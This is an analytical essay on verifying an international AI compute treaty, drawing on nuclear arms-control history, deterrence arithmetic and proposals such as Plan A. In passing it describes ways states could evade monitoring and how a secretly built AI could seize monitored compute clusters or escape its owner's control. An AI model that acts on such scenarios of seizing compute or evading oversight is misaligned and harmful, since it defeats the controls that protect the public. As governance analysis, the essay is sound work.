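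The best-known definition of effective verification comes from Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms negotiators. If the other side exceeded a treaty's limits in a militarily significant way, the United States had to detect this early enough to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Ford 2009, *FMCT Verification*). As secretary of state, James Baker later added that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations. Nitze testified in 1988 that the treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him high but not perfect confidence.

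Nitze's test allows more doubt when a violation could do less harm. New START, the 2010 treaty that expired in 2026, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The U.S. defense secretary wrote to the Senate that extra Russian warheads would have little or no effect on America's ability to retaliate, because American submarines at sea would survive any attack (U.S. Senate, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, 2010).

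Washington could therefore accept a small sample. Inspectors could count the warheads on ten missiles a year. *Verification After the New START Treaty* (Smith, 2020) puts this at 2 to 3 per cent of the force. If a tenth of Russia's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random inspections a year would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding one within a year and a 96 per cent chance within three years. If only one missile in a hundred had carried extra warheads, the chance would have been about 10 per cent a year, but such a small violation would hardly have mattered.

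Smith, who wrote a classified critique of the treaty for the Senate intelligence committee, objects that such a sample cannot establish the total. Smith also discounts Russia's apparent compliance, because "we've never found anything successfully hidden". The larger complaint is about breakout, a sudden, open departure from a treaty's limits. Many missiles carried fewer warheads than they had room for, so either country could have loaded thousands of spares in a crisis. The treaty capped launchers in storage, which the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains as a precaution against breakout, but not stored missiles or warheads. In Smith's view, Russia had little reason to cheat when it could prepare a breakout legally.

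A compute treaty could have the same weakness. If a country with 10 million H100-equivalents under perfect monitoring expelled the inspectors and could use all those chips for one training run, it would reach 10^27 FLOP in about three days. Other countries would know about the breach, but almost none could react in time. Governments that fear this need both monitoring and restrictions that take a long time to undo, such as keeping chips in small groups with little outside bandwidth.

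An agreement can also accept less doubt as the amount it permits approaches zero. Ford argued in 2009 that 30 secret nuclear weapons would not entirely upset the strategic balance if China already had 200 to 300, but that one or two would matter greatly in a country that was supposed to have none. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, likewise conclude that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on large training runs is in effect a limit of zero, while a ratio between two countries' compute is more like a limit of a hundred.

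### A significant quantity of compute

Nuclear inspectors have set numbers for both parts of Nitze's test. A "significant quantity" is the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the current values, including 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they are larger than the smallest amounts that could explode.

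The IAEA defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between the diversion of a given amount of material and its discovery. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into bomb components. The agency estimates that time pessimistically, assuming that the state already has every plant it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts.

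For compute, the significant quantity would be the smallest number of training FLOP at which a dangerous model cannot be ruled out. It would need regular revision because better algorithms keep reducing the compute required, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little. Unlike hidden plutonium, hidden chips add to the FLOP total every day they run, so a verifier has to consider the number of chips and the detection time together.

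On the same pessimistic principle, the clock should start when the hidden chips do, with the code, the data and the training method already prepared. At the earlier rate of 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year for each H100-equivalent, and with all the chips working on one run, the times are:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
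| 320,000 | 9 days | 3 months |
| 1 million | 3 days | 4 weeks |
| 4.5 million | 16 hours | 6 or 7 days |

A timely warning leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a verifier could reliably find any hidden cluster within 60 days, and governments needed another 30 to stop its work. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the verifier would then have to rule out only clusters above about 320,000 chips, instead of 80,000. If detection and response together took four weeks, a residual of one million chips would be acceptable. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a residual of that size after further tracing of known sales.

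Nobody has shown that a verifier could work that fast. The satellite study behind the present detection limits tested whether software could recognise a data centre, so its results are little guide to how soon a searcher would find a new one. A cheat could also spread the work over many sites and still finish after losing a few. Still, the calculation suggests that spending on faster searches and on an agreed procedure for shutting down a suspect site could be worth as much as spending on finding smaller clusters.

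### Three inspections or seven

From 1958 to 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. In 1958 a conference of experts concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). But the instruments could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake. The American government wanted to inspect the sites of some of the suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government regarded the inspectors as spies.

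The Americans first asked for 20 inspections a year, which would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in 1961, and in December 1962 said it would accept two or three. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, thought he was accepting an American proposal. Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had discussed the number with a Soviet deputy foreign minister without an interpreter. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviet side understood him to have said two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

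By February 1963 the United States had reduced its demand to seven inspections a year, as Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records, and President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. That April, the American and British ambassadors made Khrushchev a new offer, believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, according to the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that no technical expert had produced either figure, three inspections or seven. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept, which seismology could not settle. The original American quota implies about 100 unidentified tremors a year. If ten were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, the chance of hitting at least one test would be roughly 27 per cent with three inspections, 53 per cent with seven and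 90 per cent with twenty. Inspectors who went to the most suspicious sites would do better.

In July 1963 Khrushchev ruled out even a single inspection, but he agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for on-site inspections. The negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

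Governments can thus write rules that they are able to verify. They might set the limit on training just above the largest run that hidden chips could perform, or restrict the treaty to large data centres. They can also change what they count. Smith explains that the 1991 START treaty assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so a verifier could count the missiles and multiply. Inspectors did not have to establish how many warheads each missile actually carried. A compute treaty could similarly count each data centre as doing the most training its chips could do. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would count as 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP a year even if it only served customers. This would avoid disputes about what the chips had run, but it would be hard on honest operators and would not reveal hidden data centres.

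A rule narrowed in this way leaves people free to do whatever it no longer covers. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* describes how nuclear testing continued underground for three more decades after the treaty. Kennedy had won the support of America's military chiefs by promising them an aggressive underground testing programme. The treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it ended most of the fallout. A compute treaty that covered only large data centres might likewise push developers towards training across many small sites, and governments could lose interest in extending the treaty to those sites once the most visible clusters were under control.

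### When cheating does not pay

The Americans could reduce their demand from 20 inspections because they hoped to deter cheating, which did not require catching every test. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy's administration considered eight to ten inspections a year enough for deterrence.

Simple arithmetic shows when deterrence should work. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats successfully and loses L if it is caught, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

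p > G / (G + L)

The chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent if the gain and the loss are equal, and 91 per cent if the gain is ten times the loss. In the example with ten secret tests, seven inspections would deter a government that stood to lose as much as it could gain. Three would be enough only if the loss were at least about 2.7 times the gain.

A verifier can reach a high chance of detection by combining weaker methods. If satellites have a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden cluster and informants have a 60 per cent chance, both miss it 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent of the time, so together they have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. An 80 per cent chance deters cheating as long as the gain from cheating undetected is less than four times the loss from being caught. A third method with a 55 per cent chance would raise the total to 91 per cent.

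These calculations assume that the methods fail independently, which is doubtful for hidden compute because satellites and informants both work less well on small sites. If informants would report every site that the satellites find, the combined chance of detection stays at 60 per cent. Concealment would also lower each method's chance of success.

Deterrence depends on the chance of detecting a project before it succeeds. If searchers have a 30 per cent chance of finding a site in any one year, they have a 51 per cent chance of catching a project that takes two years, but only a 16 per cent chance of catching one that takes six months. A cheat with more chips can finish sooner and so can be harder to deter, even though the site is easier to see.

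Penalties are uncertain too. The strategist Fred Iklé asked "After Detection—What?", a question that the Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* repeats, using Iran as its example. According to the Congressional Research Service, many analysts during the Cold War expected the United States to detect Soviet violations and then do nothing, because it lacked the military means or the political will. If a government has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation but acts on only half of those it detects, a cheater faces a 40 per cent chance of punishment. Cheating is then worthwhile whenever the gain is more than two thirds of the loss. Negotiators can make punishment more certain by agreeing in advance what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences will be.

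False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a government that might be punished anyway has less reason to comply. If a government would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from punishment, deterring it requires a 50 per cent chance of detection. That rises to 55 per cent if honest governments run a 10 per cent risk of wrongful punishment.

Coe and Vaynman analyse a fuller model, in which cheating costs money and may take many attempts to succeed. A state that complies receives some of the savings from avoiding an arms race, and a state caught cheating loses them. Governments can therefore increase L through rewards as well as threats. For example, a compute treaty might guarantee members a supply of chips for permitted uses, and end the supply to any member caught hiding chips.

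### What inspectors see besides chips

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree on enough monitoring to deter cheating because a rival who looks for banned weapons also learns other things. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no such weapons may leave with a good idea of how to attack it. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why these agreements are rare, they argue, because a state can always let its rival look.

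Under any deal, monitoring must therefore be close enough to make cheating unattractive, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more monitoring than is safe to allow, no deal is possible.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most striking case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors because it believed the United States would use their access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the rest of the world, and Coe and Vaynman argue that this contributed to the 2003 war. Khrushchev had a similar fear, writing in his memoirs that if Moscow had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

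The conflict is milder when inspectors need to visit only a few civilian sites. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors could check at a small number of large plants, with a ban on making that material into weapons, which could require access to many military bases. Counting AI chips as they leave the factory is like checking the first ban, while searching for clusters of 80 chips is like checking the second, because any barracks or ministry could house one. Inspectors checking a very low limit on training would therefore need access to more sensitive places.

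For known chips, cryptographic proofs and sealed computers could ease the problem by confirming what a chip ran without exposing the model. Mauricio Baker considers developing private and secure inspection methods one of the main preparations for an AI treaty. Baker also expects states to tolerate disclosing where their data centres are, since the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases.

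Cryptography helps much less with the search for hidden chips, because an inspector who enters a hangar to confirm that it contains no chips will see what it does contain. Physical precautions can help a little. New START let the host cover a missile's warheads before inspectors counted them, if the inspectors had first examined and measured the cover. The host of a suspect hangar could drape its equipment and let inspectors measure the building's power supply and cooling. Those measurements should rule out thousands of running chips, but not a few dozen.

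Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a deliberately demanding case, in which the United States and China must declare and monitor every training run above a set size on covered chips. Daley's main claim is that familiar verification problems make one another worse. More detailed evidence gives more assurance but exposes more secrets. Better AI tools for finding violations in the evidence are also better at extracting secrets from it. Domestic opponents of the treaty can then use any remaining doubt to demand still more access.

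This argument is persuasive for logs of training runs, which contain much commercially and militarily useful detail. It is less persuasive for a factory's count of the chips it has made, because even excellent software can extract little from a serial number. More evidence may never satisfy the domestic opponents. According to the preface to Krass's 1985 book on verification, arguments about verification often conceal disagreement about whether arms control is desirable at all.

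### If a secret lead would be decisive

The United States could tolerate uncertainty about how many warheads Russia had because its submarines would survive regardless of the number. Daley raises the possibility that AI offers no such safety. A large enough lead might give one country a lasting and decisive advantage and leave its rival with no useful response. The leading country would have no incentive to join in monitoring that weakened its advantage, even if its rival welcomed it.

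A country that expected such a prize would also be very hard to deter. If the gain from cheating is 100 times the loss, the chance of detection has to exceed 99 per cent, and the methods discussed so far fall far short of that for a concealed cluster. The threshold is lower if the hidden project might fail, because deterrence depends on the gain a cheat can expect on average. If a decisive lead is worth 100 times the loss but the project has only a 5 per cent chance of achieving it, the expected gain is five times the loss and the threshold falls to 83 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of success, the threshold is 98 per cent.

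A treaty's terms affect those odds. One million hidden H100-equivalents would be about 2 per cent of the world's stock. If both countries may continue to develop AI openly, they would probably add little to what a cheating country could do legally. Under a treaty that limits everyone else to 10^24 FLOP training runs, the hidden chips could power the only large training effort in the world. A strict ban therefore increases the reward for cheating and requires a tighter bound on hidden compute.

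The injured country might be able to catch up. If it still had 10 million monitored chips, it could return them to training soon after discovering the violation and quickly use more compute than the hidden project. The same chips make breakout easy, though, so governments cannot have both a slow breakout and a fast response. Extra compute also would not immediately replace a year or two of secret research, especially if AI systems had done much of it. And catching up would not help if the danger came from a model that nobody could control. Such a model would harm the country that cheated too, but that prospect deters only a government that believes in the danger.

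In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, some deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the parties could keep adding access until they were nearly certain to detect cheating. An agreement would therefore be possible even if cheating offered a decisive advantage, but only with near-perfect monitoring. Strict chip accounting from the factory onwards might eventually come close to that for a forbidden run that takes 80,000 chips, but for a run that takes 80, it is hard to imagine any access that would be sufficient and that a major power would grant.

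Ordinary tolerances therefore look unsafe for a strict ban if governments believe that one secret success could be decisive. They are easier to defend when both countries keep developing AI and neither is sure that a temporary lead would last. Daley thinks limited monitoring for mutual warning is also most plausible under these conditions.

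## Weaker guarantees that can replace a tight bound

When rivals keep developing AI in the open, a hidden cluster has to compete with everything they do there, so governments can tolerate a larger one. Other rules also do some good while chips stay hidden. Five are worth comparing:

| Guarantee | What the verifier must establish | Search for hidden chips |
|---|---|---|
| Relative bound | Hidden compute is a small share of monitored compute | Yes, but a loose upper bound will do |
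| Supply freeze | Where every new chip went | Once, when the agreement begins |
| Mutual warning | Each declared run matches its description | Only if silence is meant to reassure |
| Condition of sale | Each model on the market has a genuine training record | None |
| Higher limit | Nobody exceeds a limit that lies beyond the reach of hidden chips | Yes, as far as the evidence goes |

### Hidden chips as a share of the total

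Plan A, the course the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*, relies on a relative bound. Under a 2029 deal, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The governments rely on any secret project being far smaller, and therefore slower, than the work they can watch, so inspectors don't have to find every chip.

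In the branch where China cheats, the AI Futures Project assumes the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research, so the open projects have 200 times as much research compute as the secret one.

One reader was baffled that the secret project seems to need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, when the scenario has it arriving in 2031 without a deal. The group behind the scenario replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the secret project has very little of it. The length of the delay depends on how much faster research goes with more compute. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, the secret project would need 400 years to do two years' work. It would need about 28 years if speed rose with the square root of compute, and about 12 if it rose with the cube root. Astral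 Codex Ten gives the group's own estimate as more than a decade before a hidden effort could become decisive, which is close to the cube-root figure.

To use this argument, a verifier needs positive proof of the open projects' compute and an upper bound on everyone else's. The secret project in the scenario has half a million chips out of 200 million, or one in 400. A bound that precise is looser than a strict training limit requires, but far tighter than present evidence supports, since public records leave more than a fifth of the 2025 stock untraced. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan, are more hopeful. They estimate that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and they expect monitoring equipment to add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. But the other 1 per cent of 200 million would be two million chips, four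 times as many as the secret project has.

The share also depends on which total is used. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's compute. In a contest between two countries, the relevant total is the research compute of whoever would have to respond to the secret project.

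A relative bound protects against a secret project overtaking the open ones. It does not stop the secret project from eventually reaching a dangerous level, and it weakens when the open projects pause. Plan A has them pause in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the best human experts, while they work on making AI safe. During the pause, their extra compute does not extend their lead, and the secret project can catch up. Astral Codex Ten therefore treats the decade as a deadline for governments, which should have got what they want from the deal by then.

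A huge monitored stock also brings dangers. A commenter on Plan A points out that the owner of a secretly built, smarter AI could use it to seize a few per cent of the monitored clusters and then run it on them. Two per cent of 200 million chips is four million, eight times what the secret project started with. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi reports Tom Davidson's related worry that if the deal collapsed, governments could turn the whole stock to AI research at once. Plan A's main answer is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country could destroy the other's data centres but would lose its own in return. A critic of the AI Futures Project objects that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, while the equivalent signal for AI would be a panel of experts who often disagree.

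The same critic dislikes the loss of privacy. If nearly all compute must be monitored and the whole economy runs on AI, governments could read almost anything people do with AI. Plan A would exempt only a small share of computing from record-keeping. The project replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger exempt share.

### Why a lower legal ceiling needs a tighter bound

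Some commenters would rather dismantle the chip supply chain. Governments would destroy the factories, the most advanced lithography machines and many existing chips, and disperse the teams that built them. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be as good as Plan A or better, though it worries about secret projects. A secret project with 100,000 chips would give its owner little strategic advantage under Plan A, but it might be the most powerful AI project anywhere if the world had given up advanced chips. By 2040, such a project could have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times as efficient and be a few years from automating AI research.

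Suppose governments want the open projects to keep a 200-to-1 advantage. The hidden project they can tolerate then shrinks in step with the research they allow:

| Research compute the agreement allows (H100-equivalents) | Largest tolerable hidden project |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 500,000 |
| 10 million | 50,000 |
| 1 million | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 500 |
| None | None |

Good production records might be enough to support the first row. In the third row, the hidden chips would fit in a building that a satellite search would probably miss.

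This matters to any government that hopes to start with lenient rules and tighten them later. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut AI development down. After a shutdown, the share of the world's research compute held in 500,000 hidden chips would rise from half a per cent to all of it. Governments that want to keep the option of a shutdown need the tighter bound before they order one.

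Defenders of dismantling reply that a secret project would have less to work with. Its owner would have to build robots, drones and more chips to turn a clever AI into power, and in a world without advanced computing other governments would notice and could bomb the sites. One commenter gives spies a better than 70 per cent chance of uncovering the project, and expects both governments to be too afraid of AI to try. Another answers that in simple two-player models each country gains from an AI somewhat more powerful than the agreed limit, wherever the limit is. The argument that other governments would notice a build-up is persuasive if the fear is conquest, but less reassuring if the fear is an AI that its owner cannot control, which might do serious harm before anyone built anything visible.

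### Freezing the supply

A supply freeze keeps the hidden stock of chips from growing, either because governments halt production or because inspectors track each new chip to a monitored site. The verifier then has to search for hidden chips only once, as Koopmanschap and Barten observed. After that, it needs a complete list of the chips that factories make and proof that each one was delivered to a monitored site.

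A hidden stock of chips also shrinks as chips wear out, if the owner cannot replace them. A commenter on Plan A guesses that most GPUs break after about five years of use. Suppose that a hidden stock starts at one million chips and that 20 per cent of the surviving chips fail each year. Suppose also that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the lower of the estimates that Barnett cites. The last column shows how many chips would have been needed at the start to do what the surviving chips can do.

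| Years since the freeze | Hidden chips still working | Equivalent number with the original methods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 million |
| 1 | 800,000 | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 512,000 | 14 million |
| 5 | 328,000 | 80 million |
| 10 | 107,000 | 6.3 billion |

At this failure rate, chip ageing reduces the danger only if algorithms improve by less than 25 per cent a year. If just 5 per cent of chips failed each year, about 600,000 would still work after ten years, and the threshold for algorithmic improvement would fall to about 5 per cent a year.

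The freeze does limit the total work that the hidden chips can ever do. If 20 per cent failed each year, a million chips would deliver about 4.5 million chip-years before the last one failed, or 5.6 × 10^28 FLOP at the earlier rate. If chips wear out through use rather than age, an owner could switch some off to spread this work over more years, but could not increase the total. The owner would still gain by waiting, because later algorithms would achieve more with each operation.

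Hidden stocks can shrink for other reasons too. Another commenter expects that new leaders and staff would create more chances for a leak, that some owners would sell their chips to a government buy-back programme, and that intelligence agencies would gather more evidence over time. A buy-back would probably work better on companies than on a ministry that had hidden its chips for strategic reasons.

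The obvious way to defeat a freeze is to make chips that inspectors never see. The discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan quotes a Reuters report that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine in 2025. The machine had not yet produced working chips, and the government wanted it to do so by 2028. If it succeeds, a list of factories that covers only today's few suppliers will be incomplete, and a freeze will depend on access to Chinese plants.

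A halt in chip production can also make a later collapse of the agreement more dangerous. If chip research continued during the halt, factories could restart with much better designs and AI development could resume faster than before. One commenter would therefore ban research on more efficient chips too. Dismantling the factories would also reduce this danger. One supporter of dismantling estimates that countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again, which would leave time to negotiate a new deal.

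### Warning without a ban

An agreement can require countries to declare large training runs without forbidding any. Daley considers such an agreement between the United States and China. It is weaker than a cap because neither side has to stop, but it gives each side time to prepare for what the other is building and makes an expensive emergency mobilisation after a surprise less likely.

Every declared run provides some of this benefit, whatever else is hidden. A monitor can use positive proofs from known chips to confirm the run's size and timing. But the absence of a declaration is informative only if an undeclared run is unlikely.

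Suppose the US government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will start a very large run in the next six months. If China declared every such run, hearing nothing would lower that estimate to zero. If China hid half of them, the estimate would fall only to 11 per cent, and if it hid all of them, the estimate would stay at 20 per cent. A warning agreement therefore loses value gradually as more runs go undeclared, whereas a single undeclared run can defeat a ban.

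That calculation overstates the agreement's value, because a country will not choose at random which runs to hide. If it declares nine routine runs and conceals a tenth that uses its best new method, its rival sees 90 per cent of the runs but may miss the only one that matters. The rival might even be worse off than without the agreement if the nine declarations made it less vigilant.

A hidden cluster also has to be found in time. One with 100,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month. If intelligence officers found it two months after the run began, the model would already exist and its owner could have copied it. Daley calls such a discovery "information, not a warning". To avoid late discovery, Daley proposes attestation during a run, a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious site, and penalties that rise in steps, such as closer inspection or the suspension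 of market access.

Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer. A country could therefore follow the rules on declaring training runs and still surprise its rival.

### Selling only models with a training record

A regulator does not have to find the chips that trained a model if the law allows companies to market a model only with a verified record of its training. The violation is then marketing a model without a valid record. A company has to reveal a model to sell it, and must then produce the record. If it trained the model on a hidden cluster, it will have no genuine record to show.

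The law could use the same tools as the rules on monitored chips:

1. During training, the company deposits a fingerprint of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with fingerprints of the data.
2. Auditors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training between two fingerprints and compare the results.
3. The regulator enters the final fingerprint in the sales licence.
4. Once the model is on sale, random cryptographic proofs confirm that customers receive answers from the licensed model.

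All four steps produce positive proofs about a known model. Any government with a large market could impose the condition without a treaty, much as the EU already attaches obligations to models sold there. The law should count publishing a model's weights for free as marketing the model. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the condition by giving the model away.

The condition prevents a secret developer from earning revenue. A run of 10^27 FLOP on 80,000 H100-equivalents for a year would cost about $1.4 billion at $2 a chip-hour. Few companies would spend that on a model they could never sell, but an army or an intelligence agency would not need to sell it.

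Secret internal use is the main gap. A company could use an unrecorded model for its own research without putting it on the market. It could also use the secret model to write training data for a second model, then train the second model openly and obtain a valid record for it. Training on another model's outputs is probably common already. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, consider it almost certain that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of Western models, despite prohibitions. A regulator could demand to know where the data came from, but a text file need not reveal which model wrote it.

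The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models that developers use internally and those that the public can use. That would reduce the advantage of keeping a model private. However, to enforce the limit, a regulator would have to check for undisclosed models, which would require an upper bound on the company's compute.

### Setting the limit by what inspectors can detect

Governments could also base the training limit on the evidence. If the residual is R H100-equivalents, a hidden project could perform at most about 3.1 × 10^22 × R FLOP in a year, even if it trained with 8-bit numbers. No hidden project could exceed a limit set at that level within a year. With a residual of 300,000, for example, the limit would be about 10^28 FLOP.

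A treaty could contain this formula instead of a fixed number, so that the limit fell as inspectors traced more chips. Countries that wanted a stricter limit would then have a reason to open more of their records. The formula should never raise the limit. Otherwise a country could gain permission for larger runs by hiding chips.

Two existing proposals already set strict caps on processing speed that are close to what a search can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list these caps as 10^19 operations a second in *A Narrow Path* and 10^20 in Aguirre's proposal, which correspond to clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Both proposals also limit training to 10^27 FLOP, but that limit is much harder to verify because four hidden sites of 20,000 chips each could reach the total in a year without any of them exceeding the higher speed cap.

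A limit of 10^28 FLOP would restrict nobody at first, because it is 20 times the compute of a frontier run. If the largest runs grew fourfold a year, they would reach it in a little over two years. If the compute needed for a given result fell threefold a year, a run at the limit after four years would achieve what would have taken about 8 × 10^29 FLOP at the start. The guarantee is useful if dangerous runs would need more compute than the limit allows, but nobody knows whether they would.

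### If better algorithms leak

A secret project can copy an algorithm far more easily than it can acquire chips. Plan A makes copying even easier by requiring companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project tries to compensate by making most progress come from additional compute, which a secret project cannot copy.

Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous model would take 10^30 FLOP to train with the methods known when the deal begins. The 500,000 hidden chips perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, 1/160 of that amount. If published research cuts the compute needed threefold a year, they could train the model in a year-long run starting after about 4.6 years. If governments halve the pace of algorithmic progress, the wait doubles to 9.2 years.

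One commenter doubts that governments could slow progress by more than half. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a paper that leaves out important details, and academics slowly realising that the company's model has become smarter. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with India's, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over an only slightly better model, so the method stays in use.

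A sudden breakthrough would help a secret project more than a steady leak would. One participant in the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that new architectures that leap ahead with much less than frontier compute have been rare, and asks why they should become more common under the plan. One possible reason is that researchers who cannot get more chips have a stronger incentive to look for methods that need fewer. Plan A partly avoids creating this incentive by letting the monitored stock of chips grow, whereas a supply freeze or a dismantled supply chain would not.

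Leaks also undermine a warning agreement, because a dangerous run can become too small to require declaration. The condition of sale is the least affected, since a model needs a training record no matter how little compute it took. But Astral Codex Ten argues that if university-grade hardware became enough to train a dangerous model, agreements that do not rely on trust would become impossible, because anyone could hide a few scattered machines.

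### If AI speeds up AI research

Once AI systems can do AI research, a secret project no longer has to wait for leaks. The open projects would have 200 times as much compute for running AI researchers, but Plan A would restrain those researchers. Models released to the public are supposed to be bad at AI research, and the open projects eventually pause, but the secret project would follow neither rule. If governments allowed only 1 per cent of the open projects' research compute to go to making models more capable, their effective advantage would be 2 to 1.

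A stolen model would be worse, because the thief could skip training and immediately run expert-level AI on the hidden chips. Plan A would guard against theft by making data centres' outside connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and by searching people for storage drives as they enter and leave. A relative bound on chips therefore depends on good security at the monitored sites.

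Faster research also shortens the notice that a declaration provides. It makes secret internal use more valuable to a company under a condition of sale, because a model that helps build its successor may be worth far more than the revenue its owner gives up by not selling it.

### If the first to succeed keeps the lead

If the first country to build a much more capable AI gained a lasting advantage, the effect would differ greatly across the five guarantees. A relative bound should work reasonably well while the open projects are still advancing, because a cheat would have to win with half a per cent of the research compute. Daley argued that the leader would have little reason to join a warning agreement, so one might never begin. The AI Futures Project likewise expects the country that is behind to want a deal more than the leader does.

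A supply freeze would encourage countries to hide chips before it took effect, since whoever hid the most would keep an advantage for years. A higher limit would let a country win the race legally. A condition of sale would not deter a government that expected the model to bring it power instead of revenue.

### Monitoring only what owners choose to show

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors cannot find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". A government could then run its harmless work under inspection and its forbidden work at hidden sites. The inspections might even make matters worse by giving other countries false confidence.

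Dodge and Hochberg go further and call meaningful verification almost impossible against an adversary. They note that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could see. They also argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would ensure that nobody in China obeyed it. They think the United States should deny China and its allies chips, software and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as possible. They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the verification claim, and that they edited it.

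The legal brief example is a good argument against rules about how people use AI, but a limit on total compute does not require inspectors to distinguish between uses. Production accounting can also show how many chips are missing without showing where they are, and a relative bound needs only that number. A strict ban on training needs that number to be far smaller, so the objection is much harder to answer in that case.

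Export controls, Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, also depend on knowing where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge that enforcement is imperfect. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought to use restricted chips through cloud services. The controls work as well as they do because a few companies dominate production, and the same concentration would help a treaty's inspectors count chips. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that these production bottlenecks will be half as effective in five to ten years, which would weaken both approaches.

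Their argument about unequal compliance is stronger. A secret American project would have to stay hidden from American journalists, courts and whistleblowers, while a Chinese one would face fewer of these risks. Equal inspection rights would therefore leave more doubt about China's compliance than about America's. Plan A's designers try to allow for this by assuming that each side cheats as much as it can. An American negotiator could also insist on a larger margin for chips hidden in China, though China would probably ask for something in return.

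Dodge and Hochberg also give an example of detection without a response: other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it.
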